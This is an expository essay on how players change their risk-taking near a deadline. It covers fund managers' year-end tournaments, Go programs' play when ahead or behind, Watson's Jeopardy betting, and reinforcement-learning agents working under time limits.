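In other settings people take too little risk. Researchers ran three experiments on a race similar to Pig, in which players could hold what they had or roll for more and risk a temporary setback. The players held more often than the equilibrium strategy calls for. Asness and Brown suggest that hockey coaches are cautious for a similar reason. Pulling the goalie early makes it likely that a team two goals down will soon be three down, which almost settles the game, and coaches may be reluctant to "lock in" a loss this way.

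A dislike of losses could explain both the reckless bettor and the cautious dice player, but only if they use different reference points. The bettor wants to return to the morning's balance, while the dice player may fear losing points already collected. If researchers can choose the reference point after seeing the behaviour, a dislike of losses can explain almost any result. To test the explanation, they need to set the reference point beforehand or change it during the experiment.

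The dice experiments came close to such a test. Players became much less cautious when they had to commit in advance to how long they would keep rolling. This fits the idea that they had been protecting points they had already collected, since a player who decides before the first roll has none to lose. But committing in advance may also have helped them think more clearly about the odds.

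## Testing for the pattern in fund managers' records

Mutual funds invest savers' money for a fee, usually a fixed percentage of the assets. Thousands of funds compete over periods that end on the same date, and their returns are published. Since the 1990s, economists have used these returns to test whether managers gamble when behind and play safe when ahead. They disagree, sometimes about the direction of the effect, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure risk.

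### Why the end of the year matters

The calendar year works as a horizon for fund managers because of how savers respond to year-end results, even though the fund keeps its assets and the manager usually keeps the job. Basak and Makarov (2010), in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, point out that the press publishes many popular fund rankings around the end of the year, and that households use them to decide where to invest. A high rank brings in new money and therefore more fees, and a manager's pay typically rises with the size of the fund.

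*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* measured how new money varied with rank among US share funds from 1999 to 2022. Funds that finished in the top twentieth of their category took in new money worth nearly 12% of their assets over the following year. Moving up the ranking brought in the most extra money within the top fifth and less further down.

Suppose a strong finish attracts new money equal to 12% of a fund's assets, a middling finish attracts none, and a weak finish leads savers to withdraw 4%. A manager heading for a middling finish could take a fair bet with equal chances of a strong or weak finish. The fund would then take in new money equal to 4% of its assets on average. For a $1 billion fund with a 1% fee, that is worth an extra $400,000 a year in fees, although the bet adds nothing to savers' average return.

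The manager's reward therefore resembles a call option, which is the right to buy something later at a price fixed now. The holder profits if the market price rises far enough and loses at most the cost of the option if it falls, so a wider spread of possible prices makes the option more valuable. The comparison is loose, because weak funds lose some money.

*Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1997) estimated how the flow of investors' money into and out of growth funds and growth-and-income funds depended on performance between 1982 and 1992. Chevalier and Ellison used these estimates to work out whether a fund with a given return so far would gain or lose investors' money by taking more risk. They then compared the shares each fund held in September with those it held in December, as the working-paper version explains (Chevalier and Ellison,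 1995). Funds changed their risk in the direction that the estimates showed would attract more money.

### The standard test

*Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) described the yearly competition as a tournament, and most later tests have followed its method. The simplest version of the test has four steps.

1. At the end of June, rank the funds in each category by their return since January. Call the top half winners and the bottom half losers.
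2. Divide each fund's volatility in the second half of the year, $\sigma_2$, by its volatility in the first half, $\sigma_1$. A fund that goes from 15% to 18% has a ratio of 1.2.
3. Separate the funds whose ratio is above the median for their category and year from those whose ratio is below it. This allows for changes in volatility that affect the whole market.
4. Count the funds in each of the four combinations. If rank made no difference, each would contain about a quarter of the funds. If losers gamble, too many losers will have high ratios and too many winners will have low ones.

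Brown and colleagues studied 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. Mid-year losers tended to increase their volatility more than winners did, and the effect grew stronger as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance. One would expect this if flows were the cause. But the effect was not stable. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, note that Brown and colleagues found a difference between winners and losers for 1986–1991 but not for 1980–1985.

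A table of counts shows how often losers had higher ratios, but not how much risk they added. It also only compares losers with winners, so the same table would result if losers gambled and winners did nothing, if losers did nothing and winners played safe, or if everyone cut risk and winners cut it most. Many later studies estimate how the difference $\sigma_2-\sigma_1$ varies with rank, which at least gives the size of the effect.

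### Monthly and daily returns

With monthly data, each half-year provides only six returns from which to estimate a fund's volatility. If returns are independent and normally distributed, the typical error in an estimate from $n$ returns is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}.$$

The standard error of a volatility estimate is about 32% of the true value with six monthly returns and 6% with 125 daily ones. With the monthly returns, a fund whose volatility stayed at 15% could easily appear to have gone from 11% in one half-year to 19% in the next.

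Errors of this kind should make a real effect harder to find, not create a false one. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found a more serious problem. Losers appeared to raise their risk relative to winners in monthly returns, but not in daily returns. Busse attributes the difference to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to resemble the previous day's.

When returns have this tendency, daily movements add up over a month instead of partly cancelling out. A correlation of 0.1 between one day's return and the next makes monthly returns about 10% more volatile than if daily returns of the same size were independent. A rise in autocorrelation can therefore increase a fund's monthly volatility even if its daily movements get no larger.

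### How the ranking can create the effect

Tests that use daily data can still be biased. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, showed that ranking funds by return also tends to sort them by risk. If risk then drifts back towards its usual level, the test shows tournament behaviour where there is none.

Imagine 100 managers who never look at the rankings. At the start of each half-year, each tosses a coin to choose between a calm portfolio with 10% volatility and a bold one with 20%. The market rises in the first half of the year, so bold portfolios tend to do better, and 40 of the 50 bold funds finish in the top half of the rankings. The managers then toss their coins again, with these results on average.

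| Mid-year position | First-half volatility | Second-half volatility | Funds that raised risk | Funds that cut risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 winners | 18% | 15% | 5 | 20 |
| 50 losers | 12% | 15% | 20 | 5 |

The losers seem to be gambling and the winners protecting their lead, although no manager responded to anything. If the market had fallen instead, most of the bold funds would have been losers. The two rows would have swapped places, and the winners would have seemed to be gambling.

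Comparing only funds that were equally volatile in the first half removes the false pattern. Among the bold funds, half of the winners (20 of 40) and half of the losers (5 of 10) cut their risk. Karoui and Meier (2015), in *A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests*, explain that Schwarz's criticism applies to regressions as well as to tables of counts.

After correcting for the bias, Schwarz still found that losers increased their risk in the second half of the year, whether or not the market had done well in the first half. Brown and colleagues' conclusion may therefore be right even though their test was unreliable.

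### Fear of dismissal

A manager who is behind may have good reason not to gamble, because a terrible year could cost him his job. Kempf and colleagues argue that this fear dominates when markets fall. Savers then put little new money into even the best funds, so a top place is worth less. Fund companies close weak funds and open few new ones, and a dismissed manager has trouble finding another job. In a rising market, managers can attract more new money and face less risk of unemployment.

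Kempf and colleagues tested this with 18,924 yearly observations of US funds from 1980 to 2003. They used each fund's holdings to calculate how volatile the portfolio it held in the second half of the year would have been if every share had kept its first-half volatility. They compared this with the volatility of the first-half portfolio, so the difference reflects only what the manager bought and sold, not changes in the shares themselves.

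In the seven years when the market fell in the first half, winners increased this intended risk more than losers did. The gap between the best and worst funds was 1.6 percentage points, or about a tenth of the average fund's volatility. In the other years, losers increased it more. When the market's first-half return was ten percentage points higher, the losers' increase relative to the winners' was about one percentage point larger. Over the whole sample, the two patterns cancelled out, so rank had practically no effect.

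This could explain why earlier studies disagreed. However, the same reversal appears in the coin-tossing example, where fear plays no part. Using holdings doesn't rule this out, because the imaginary managers also change their portfolios, and a real manager may return to their usual level of risk after a bold half-year. Kempf and colleagues still found the reversal after allowing for managers who offset unexpected changes in risk, but this adjustment doesn't cover a manager who was deliberately bold for six months and then stopped.

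Schwarz's corrected result also counts against Kempf and colleagues' explanation, because it did not depend on the market's first-half return. Managers probably do fear dismissal in bad years, and Kempf and colleagues confirm that managers lose their jobs more often after the market has fallen. But it is doubtful whether this fear caused the reversal in the data.

### Why a leader might take more risk

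A tournament does not necessarily make losers take more risk than winners, even when managers have no fear of dismissal. In a 2003 model by Taylor, two managers choose between a risky investment and a riskless one, and the leader tries to match the other manager's choice to protect the lead.

Suppose the trailing manager has a 45% chance of overtaking if he holds shares while the leader holds cash, and a 30% chance if he holds cash while the leader holds shares. The first chance is higher because shares rise on average. If both make the same choice, the leader wins. As in the research race, both choose at random in equilibrium. The leader holds shares 60% of the time and the trailing manager 40%, which gives the trailing manager an 18% chance of winning whichever he chooses. The leader is therefore more likely than the trailing manager to hold shares, the riskier option, although shares also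 have the better average return and so aren't a gamble in the strict sense.

Basak and Makarov reach a similar conclusion for a very large number of managers, none of whom can affect the others. Their managers care only about average wealth, and the shares in their basic model have no better average return than cash. New money depends on how far a fund finishes above or below the industry average, and each further improvement brings in more new money than the last. Each manager therefore wants to be as different from the average as possible.

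Let $r$ be the value at mid-year of a dollar that savers put into the fund in January, $\bar r$ the industry's average value, and $a$ the share of the industry's money in the stock market. If the market then moves by an unexpected $\varepsilon$, the gap between the fund and the average changes by

$$(r-a\bar r)\,\varepsilon \ \text{ if the fund holds shares,}\qquad -a\bar r\,\varepsilon \ \text{ if it holds cash.}$$

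Shares produce the larger change when $r$ is above $2a\bar r$. For example, if the funds' mid-year values are spread evenly between $0.80 and $1.20, the balance comes when about half the industry's money is in shares. A 10% market move then changes the gap for the top fund by about 7 cents if it holds shares and 5 cents if it holds cash. For the bottom fund, the figures are 3 cents and 5 cents. The leader should choose shares and the laggard cash, because the same percentage move in shares changes the value of a larger fund by more.

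Under the standard test, the bottom fund's move into cash would count as evidence against a tournament, even though holding cash is the fund's best way to stand out. In practice, share funds rarely move entirely into cash, so the model is more useful for showing that the test can fail to detect a tournament than for predicting what funds will do.

A mid-year ranking would not be enough to predict how managers who dislike risk will invest. In *Strategic Asset Allocation in Money Management*, Basak and Makarov (2011) study two such managers competing for new money. When their results are close, the more cautious manager reduces her volatility below its normal level and the bolder one increases hers, because each wants to avoid a draw. A manager who is well behind has little chance of attracting new money, so she invests much as she would without a contest.

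### Leaders who protect a large lead

In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, only a large lead is worth protecting, because the leader has to beat every rival, and when there are many, at least one will probably do well. Suppose a leader faces ten rivals who are level with one another, and each rival's result over the rest of the contest has a standard deviation of 10 points. A leader who is 5 points ahead wins only 2.5% of the time by playing safe, compared with about 18% by taking as much risk as the rivals. With a 25-point lead, playing safe wins 94% of the time, and taking that risk wins about 80%.

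The paper tests this with 58,419 yearly observations and daily returns. It defines leaders as the top fifth of funds at mid-year and trailers as the bottom fifth. In the second half of the year, leaders cut their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than funds in the middle did. Trailers also cut theirs by 0.34 points more than the middle group, so on these figures, mutual funds that were behind did not gamble.

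Among the leaders, only those far ahead cut their volatility sharply. The table shows changes in volatility relative to other funds, in percentage points, for each ranking date.

| Position when ranked | Ranked at start of July | Ranked at start of October | Ranked at start of December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20%, but not top 10% | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Top 10%, but not top 5% | +0.01 | −0.80 | −1.14 |
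| Top 5% | −1.90 | −2.13 | −2.27 |

This fits the prediction well, because a smaller lead should become worth protecting as the year-end approaches. The paper also estimates that a fund ten percentage points further ahead cuts its volatility by 6.3 points more, but few leads are nearly that large. In July, the median leader was 1.5 points above the cut-off for the top fifth.

A return to normal risk could explain part of this. Very volatile funds are likely to finish near the top or near the bottom, and if their volatility later falls back, funds at both extremes will seem to have cut risk. The paper found this pattern in July. Its main regression compares each fund with its own first half but doesn't compare funds that started with the same volatility. The paper also removes the effect of broad market movements, which helps with the bias from a rising or falling market but not with this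 one.

The later rankings are harder to explain as volatile funds simply calming down. As December approached, the leaders' extra cut rose from 0.42 to 0.82 points, while the trailers' cut became too small to distinguish from zero. Calming down alone should not have changed the cut in opposite directions at the two ends of the ranking. This is reasonable evidence that leaders protect large leads late in the year. The trailers' behaviour is still unexplained, though the paper suggests fear of dismissal as one possibility.

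### Hedge funds

Hedge funds should provide a stronger test. They can borrow heavily, and their managers usually receive a share of the profits on top of a fixed fee. Most have a *high-water mark*, the highest value the fund has reached. A fund that falls from $100 to $80 has to gain 25% before its manager earns a share of the profits again. The manager doesn't pay directly for a further loss, but it increases the gain needed to get back to the mark.

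But a manager also has reason to keep the fund open. *The economics of hedge funds* (Lan, Wang and Yang, 2013) models a manager who is risk-neutral but cuts borrowing after losses, because closure would end all future fees. The paper estimates that most of the manager's pay comes from the fixed fee, which continues as long as the fund stays open.

Andrews and Gadgil (2024), in *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, tested these ideas at the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury. They used 10,274 yearly observations from 2013 to 2022, taken from confidential reports to the financial regulator. Earlier studies relied on commercial databases, where funds can leave out poor results.

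The average fund had a monthly volatility of 4%. From the first half of the year to the second, the change in volatility was 0.4 percentage points higher for the worst fifth of funds than for those in the middle, and 0.2 points higher for the best fifth. Andrews and Gadgil suggest that the worst managers are trying to avoid dismissal, while the best are safe in their jobs and can try for even larger rewards. Funds below their estimated high-water mark also increased their volatility by 0.1 points more than funds above it.

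Even at face value, this is modest gambling. Suppose a fund in the bottom fifth expects to finish 10 percentage points short of its target. Raising its monthly volatility from 4% to 4.4% for the last six months would increase its chance of reaching the target from about 15% to 18%.

Andrews and Gadgil compare funds with the same first-half volatility, which guards against the sorting bias. The correction is large, since each extra point of first-half volatility went with a later increase that was nearly half a point smaller. But they estimate volatility from six monthly returns, so two funds with the same measured volatility may differ in their true volatility. The fund with the extreme result, good or bad, is more likely to be the more volatile one. Its measured volatility will then tend to rise in the second half even if its manager changes nothing, which could produce increases at both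 ends of the ranking.

It would not easily explain why the increase was larger for the worst fifth. That difference, however, depends heavily on 2022, when share prices had fallen sharply by mid-year. Andrews and Gadgil's yearly estimates, averaged over the ten years, show an increase of 0.36 points for the worst fifth and 0.13 for the best. Without 2022, the averages are 0.24 and 0.20. Andrews and Gadgil conclude that no single year drives their results, which seems right for the increases in both groups but not for the gap between them.

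Better evidence comes from looking at which funds changed their risk. Among the worst-performing fifth of funds, those whose investors could withdraw all their money within 30 days increased their monthly volatility by 0.2 points more than those whose investors could withdraw none in that time. Withdrawal terms made no difference among the best-performing fifth. Funds with a few dominant investors showed a similar pattern. Poor measurement would have to affect only the losing funds to produce these results. Fear of withdrawals is a simpler explanation, since it gives losing managers an obvious reason to try to recover quickly.

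The worst performers also increased their leverage, measured here as total positions (including derivatives) relative to the fund's own assets, by about 10 percentage points more than other funds did. This was a small change, since the average fund's positions were five times its assets. Funds that borrowed responded less to poor results than funds that did not, perhaps because their lenders were monitoring them.

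The best performers' returns followed an index of hedge funds less closely than before. A leader who wanted to protect a place in the ranking should have followed it more closely. The worst performers' returns responded more strongly to the index. Laggards can stand out by magnifying the industry's movements, but they then depend on the industry moving in the right direction.

### What the fund record establishes

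The reward for a top finish is well documented. The most direct way to test whether it causes risk shifting is to see what happens when it changes. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* finds that before 2000, poor performers took more risk towards the end of the year, but afterwards they did not. Risk shifting declined when flows of investors' money became less sharply tilted towards the best funds. Ma, in *Flow-Performance Relationship and Tournament Behavior in the Mutual Fund Industry*, likewise finds more risk shifting when that tilt is stronger.

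The timing of the other results fits this. Brown and colleagues found that the effect grew as investors became more aware of performance, while *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, whose data begin in 1999, found no gambling by trailing funds. But other things also changed over those decades, including the size of the industry and the quality of the data, so the timing alone can't show that flows were responsible.

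For mutual funds, the best-supported finding is that those with a large lead reduce their risk late in the year. The evidence that losers once took more risk relative to winners is weaker, and there is little sign that they have done so in this century. Some hedge funds that are behind probably do gamble, especially when their investors can leave quickly, but the added risk is small. These records offer little support for the idea that a steep reward for the top places makes every trailing manager reckless.

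## How game-playing programs behave when winning and losing

In the board game Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones and try to control the larger share of the board. White moves second and receives extra points, called *komi*, to compensate. Komi is usually 6.5 or 7.5, and the half point rules out draws. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty, so the game has an end-of-horizon criterion, and the target is a lead of half a point.

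Strong Go programs choose moves by *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which tries many continuations and concentrates on those that have gone well so far. Early versions finished each continuation with quick, partly random moves and counted the wins. Later programs instead evaluate positions with a neural network trained on games the program plays against itself, each recorded as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. The network therefore estimates the program's chance of beating a copy of itself from a given position. If one move wins by half a point 99% of the time and another wins by 50 points 98% of the time, the program should choose the first.

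### Slack when ahead, wild when behind

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) report in *SAI* that programs trained on wins and losses choose inferior moves when they are ahead and often win by a small margin. Some of this is sensible caution, because a quiet move that gives up five points may remove the opponent's last chance of an upset. But if every reasonable move is almost certain to win, the program gains nothing by keeping its extra points, like the agent with a turn to spare in the three-turn game.

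The points a program gives up when it is ahead would have been useful if it had misjudged the position. In a handicap game, the weaker player starts with several free stones. Baudiš (2011) observed that this head start was in some ways a disadvantage for a computer playing a strong human, because MCTS programs played so badly with a large lead.

Even a small error in the target can make a program lose. If a program playing White assumes a komi of 7.5 and settles for a half-point win, it loses by half a point when the komi is 6.5. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) cites a loss by the program DeepZenGo to Mi Yuting, one of the world's best players, as a case in which this one-point difference mattered.

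These programs often played worse when they were behind. Tian and Zhu (2015) list this among the weaknesses of Darkforest, a Go program they built at Facebook. In a losing position, it "plays bad moves like other MCTS bots and loses more" (*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*).

The best-known example is from 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo lost the fourth game after an unexpected move by Lee, move 78. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that this estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo, already losing because it had misjudged the position, then made several moves that baffled expert commentators, and it later resigned.

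### Is this rational gambling?

Go has no dice or hidden cards. With perfect play, one side wins from any position, so a player in a lost position can win only if the opponent makes a mistake. The spread of possible results comes from the opponent's errors and from the program's own uncertainty about the position.

A losing player can still gamble sensibly by making the game complicated. Suppose a quiet move has a 2% chance of winning through an opponent's mistake and otherwise loses by 10 points, while an invasion has a 10% chance and otherwise loses by 25. The invasion is the better move, although it loses more points on average. David Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, notes that strong players of many strategy games look for complications when losing and prefer simple moves when winning.

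The invasion is a good idea only if the estimated 10% chance of success is right for the actual opponent. If a program finishes its simulated games with partly random moves, a crude threat may succeed in 10% of them because the simulated opponent fails to answer it. A competent human will always answer it, so the real chance is zero. A program that assumes its opponent is a copy of itself can make the reverse mistake and overlook a trap that would catch a weaker player.

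When every move's chance of winning is close to zero, the program may be unable to tell good moves from bad ones. Baudiš attributes the poor choices to a low signal-to-noise ratio. To see how quickly the signal disappears, suppose one move is 5 points better than another, each simulated game's final margin has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the program simulates 1,000 games for each move.

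| Average deficit after each move | Wins with better move | Wins with worse move | Chance that the worse move does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 points | 500 | 309 | almost 0% |
| 20 or 25 points | 23 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 25 or 30 points | 6 | 1.3 | 5% |
| 30 or 35 points | 1.3 | 0.2 | 34% |
| 35 or 40 points | 0.2 | 0.03 | 80% |

In the last row, both moves usually win none of their simulated games, so the results don't show which is better. They also don't show this when the program is equally far ahead, because it rarely loses a simulated game with either move.

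Neural networks replace much of this sampling noise with estimation errors. An error of one percentage point hardly matters when choosing between moves that win 50% and 31% of the time, but it is much larger than the difference between 0.1% and 0.02%. The network may also have trained on few positions where a win is this unlikely. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, trained on self-play games in which a player who was clearly losing resigned.

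In neural-network programs, the search favours moves that the network rates as typical of good play, as well as moves with a high estimated value. David Wu points out that if every move has the same estimated value, the search divides its effort roughly according to these ratings. A program that is certain to lose may therefore keep playing normal-looking moves, unless small errors in its estimates lead it to choose others.

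A sound long shot and a move chosen by noise can look the same in a single game, but testing can tell them apart. If someone repeats the search with new random numbers, a sound long shot should keep ranking first, and more search should make the preference clearer. It should also win more often than the quiet move when the program plays out the position many times against the intended opponent. A move chosen by noise will change from one search to the next and lose points without winning more games.

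### Moving the target during the search

*Dynamic komi* adjusts the number of points the program needs while it is searching. Wu and colleagues describe a version that works as follows.

1. The program simulates some games and calculates the average final score.
2. It changes the komi by a fraction of that score, in the direction that makes the game more even.
3. It continues the search, counting each simulated game as a win or a loss under the new komi.
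4. It repeats the adjustment before the next move, or after a set number of simulated games.

Suppose the program is choosing between two moves, one leaving it 30 points behind and the other 35. If it shifts the komi by half of the 30-point deficit, the moves count as 15 and 20 points behind. The program then wins about 67 of 1,000 simulated games with the first move and 23 with the second, so it can easily tell which is better. When the program is ahead, the shift raises the score it needs to win a simulated game, which gives it a reason to keep its extra points.

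Another version raises or lowers the komi one point at a time until the estimated chance of winning falls within a chosen range, such as 45% to 50%.

With this adjustment, a program that needs 30 points but plays as if it needed 15 may settle for a smaller loss. Programs therefore adjust more early in the game, when the estimates are rough and the opponent has time to make mistakes, and less towards the end.

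Wu and colleagues tested their own version in handicap games against a standard opponent.

| Handicap | Wins without dynamic komi | Wins with dynamic komi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 stone | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 stones | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 stones | 30.4% | 41.6% |
| 4 stones | 10.8% | 18.4% |

At least some of the uncorrected program's play must have been plain error rather than rational gambling. If it had been taking well-judged long shots, a change that made it play as if the game were closer should have lowered its chance of winning, but the program won more games at every handicap after the change. However, the test used only one program and one opponent.

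### Giving credit for points

Rewarding the program for the final score instead of the win would be a more direct solution, but Morandin and colleagues explain why this makes a program weaker. Suppose one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, while another wins by 50 points 40% of the time and otherwise loses by 20. The second move has a higher average score, 8 points against 0.4, but loses 60% of the time.

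SAI, the program that Morandin and colleagues built, keeps the chance of winning as its measure but calculates it for many different handicaps. Its network produces two numbers for each position, the expected lead $\alpha$ and a value $\beta$ that is higher when the result is more settled. If $x$ is an imaginary bonus for the player, and $\alpha$ already includes the real komi, the chance of winning is

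$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha+x)}}.$$

The program then averages this chance over values of $x$ from zero to a bonus or penalty that would make the current position more even. For example, suppose it is 30 points ahead with $\beta=0.3$, and it can either keep the whole lead or play a lazy move that gives up 10 points. Its real chance of winning is 99.99% with the first move and 99.75% with the second. Averaged over penalties from 0 to 30 points, the figures are 92% and 66%, so the lazy move looks much worse.

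SAI sets the range from the position before the move. If it recalculated the range after a blunder, it would add a bonus for being behind, which would hide part of the damage.

The 2018 version played on a 7×7 board. In a second paper, *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) moved to a 9×9 board and reported that the program reached superhuman strength, played well with handicaps and could keep inferior moves to a minimum. These results don't show how well the method works on the full 19×19 board.

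KataGo, David Wu's program, does play on the full board. It adds a limited reward for points to the usual reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. If $x$ is the final lead, $x_0$ the lead that the network expects at the start of the search and $b$ the width of the board, the extra reward is

$$c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right).$$

The weight $c$ was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The curve is steepest at the expected lead, so gaining or losing a few points makes a difference even when the game is already won or lost. It flattens on both sides, so an unlikely gain of 100 points adds little.

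The extra reward for points can never outweigh the difference between a certain win and a certain loss, but it can lead KataGo to give up some chance of winning. With $c=0.4$ and a full-size board, 10 more points than expected are worth about 0.12, the same as a rise of about 6 percentage points in the chance of winning. KataGo should therefore accept a slightly riskier game for a clearly better score.

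As a side effect, the flat ends of the curve work like a mild form of truncated loss. Suppose KataGo is so far ahead that it can't lose, and a move has a four-in-five chance of gaining 10 points and a one-in-five chance of losing 40. The move gains nothing on average, but under the formula the 40-point loss is only 2.3 times as bad as a 10-point one, so KataGo should prefer this move to one that leaves the score unchanged.

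David Wu added the reward for points to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps, and he does not report its effect on strength. His paper does report that, in a short training run, KataGo's rating was 190 points lower when the network did not learn to predict the final score and who would own each part of the board. With that gap, the full version would win about three games in four. The difference shows how much learning those predictions helped training, not how the reward affected strength.

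*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) called KataGo the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo's later versions still reward points as well as wins, and in handicap games they can also allow for an opponent that searches less deeply. The reports about Darkforest and AlphaGo are therefore a poor guide to how such a program will play when it is far ahead or behind, though they remain relevant to any program that learns only from wins and losses.

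### Watson's bets on *Jeopardy!*

IBM's program Watson played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which the odds were easier to estimate. Three contestants compete to answer clues, and the one with the most money at the end wins. A correct answer adds the clue's value to the contestant's score, and a wrong answer subtracts it. On a few clues, called Daily Doubles, the contestant who finds the clue chooses how much to bet. In the last round, Final Jeopardy, all the contestants bet in secret.

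Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, explain how Watson chose its bets. Let $p$ be its chance of answering correctly, $S$ its score and $V$ its estimated chance of winning the game from a given score. The value of a bet is then

$$p\,V(S+\text{bet})+(1-p)\,V(S-\text{bet}).$$

Watson calculated this for many possible bets. It estimated $V$ with a neural network trained on millions of simulated games, and near the end of a game it simulated the remaining clues directly. The team based the simulated opponents on the habits of real contestants in about 3,000 past episodes. Before Watson played 55 practice games against former champions, the simulator predicted that Watson would win 72.4% of them, and Watson won 70.9%.

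Watson's willingness to take risks followed the scores closely because it had records of how often people made mistakes, whereas a Go program has to guess how its opponent might go wrong. Suppose one ordinary clue worth $2,000 remains before Final Jeopardy, and Watson's opponents have $13,000 and $6,600. If Watson has just under $13,000, it should try to answer even with only a 12% chance of being right, which would lose it $1,520 on average. If it has just over $13,000, it should try only with at least a 65% chance, even though anything above 50% would gain it money on average.

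In another case, a wrong answer would not have hurt Watson's chance of winning. Watson had $28,000, its nearest opponent had $13,500 and the last clue before Final Jeopardy was worth $800. A correct answer would have put the game out of reach. A wrong one would have left Watson with $27,200, still more than double its opponent's score. Whether Watson answered wrongly or didn't answer, the opponent would have needed to answer the clue correctly to stay in contention. Watson should therefore have tried to answer, however low its confidence.

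A player who is behind sometimes has a better chance of winning with a small bet. Suppose that before Final Jeopardy the leader has $20,000, the second contestant has $14,000 and the third is too far back to matter. The leader will normally bet $8,001, enough to win with a correct answer even if the second contestant doubles their money. A wrong answer leaves the leader with $11,999. If the second contestant bets $2,000 or less, they win whenever the leader is wrong, whereas betting everything would require them to answer correctly too.

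If each contestant is right half the time and their answers are unrelated, the small bet wins 50% of the time and the large bet 25%. Contestants tend to know the same things, which lowers the large bet's chance to about 17.5%. The leader can respond with a small bet, but then loses to an opponent who bets everything and answers correctly. As in Cabral's research race, the leader wants to match the opponent's choice.

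Human contestants often judged these risks badly. When Tesauro and colleagues replaced the bets in 2,092 past Final Jeopardy rounds with ones calculated by Watson's method, the share of games won by contestants in second place rose from 28.2% to 34.4%. This assumes that the other contestants would not have changed their bets.

On the last Daily Double, contestants who were behind bet $3,120 on average, while the recommended bet averaged $6,970. Betting too little lowered their chance of winning by about 5 percentage points per bet. Leaders also bet too little, but this lowered their chance by only 1 or 2 points. Contestants answer more than half of such clues correctly, so these bets were mostly favourable, and the trailing contestants were turning down good bets as well as avoiding risk.

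Watson also bet heavily when it was ahead if the odds were good enough. In one practice game, it had $11,000, each opponent had $4,200, and it estimated a 75% chance of answering a Daily Double correctly. Its betting calculation recommended a bet of about $9,300. At 45%, the calculation would have recommended the minimum of $5.

Watson actually bet $6,700, because the team had added a penalty for bets whose possible results varied widely and a limit on how far a wrong answer could lower its chance of winning. With exact estimates, these controls could only have lowered Watson's chance of winning. But its estimates contained errors, and in some late positions the limit improved its results by stopping the network from betting too much. Overall, the controls cut the average risk of a Daily Double bet from 16.4% to 11.3%, and lowered Watson's expected chance of winning a game by only 0.3%.

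## What reinforcement-learning agents learn to do near a time limit

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It practises in *episodes*, which are complete runs of the task, and tries to maximise its average *return*, the total reward from an episode. Designers usually discount later rewards, for example by 1% per step. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the version with a fixed number of steps per episode, in which the odds of each outcome and the rewards may change between steps.

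A learning agent doesn't know the odds in advance, so it can't use backward induction. Whether it learns to change tactics near the end depends on what it can observe and how its training treats the time limit. Harada showed in 1997 that such agents need to know how much time is left, but according to Pardo and colleagues, the designers of popular benchmarks largely overlooked this. In 2018, Pardo's team compared agents that received the remaining time as an input with agents that didn't. They trained most of the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method.

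### Overtaking in a queue of cars

In one of these tasks, Queue of Cars, the agent drives a car stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from an exit. At each step it can wait or overtake. Waiting moves the car forward one slot half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time, causes a crash 10% of the time and otherwise leaves it in place. A crash ends the episode. The agent earns 1 point if it reaches the exit before time runs out, and nothing otherwise.

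Suppose the car is one slot from the exit with two steps left. If the agent waits first and overtakes only if waiting fails, it succeeds 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of the time. If it overtakes first, it succeeds 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88% of the time, because a crash would prevent a second attempt. With one step left, there is no second attempt, and overtaking succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for waiting.

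The same reasoning applies further back. Let $a$ be the agent's best chance of success after this step if the car has moved forward, and $b$ its best chance if the car has stayed put. Waiting gives a $0.5a+0.5b$ chance of success and overtaking gives $0.8a+0.1b$, so the agent should wait whenever $b$ is more than three quarters of $a$. Without discounting, this gives the following map.

| Slots to the exit | Overtake if this many steps or fewer remain | Best chance of success with that many steps |
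|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 3 | 78% |
| 3 | 4 | 68% |
| 5 | 7 | 59% |
| 7 | 9 | 45% |
| 9 | 12 | 40% |

The agent should start overtaking when it has about one and a third steps left per slot. Waiting takes two steps per slot on average, so the agent should sometimes wait even when it is behind schedule. With nine slots to go and 13 steps left, waiting throughout would gain only 6.5 slots on average, but the agent should still wait on the first step because it can start overtaking if the queue doesn't move. If fewer steps remain than slots, it can't reach the exit and its choice makes no difference.

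Pardo and colleagues plotted how often trained agents chose to overtake at each position and remaining time. They report that agents with a clock learned to adapt optimally to both. Agents without one could learn only a fixed mix of waiting and overtaking for each position, and they learned different, inferior mixes depending on the random seed used in training.

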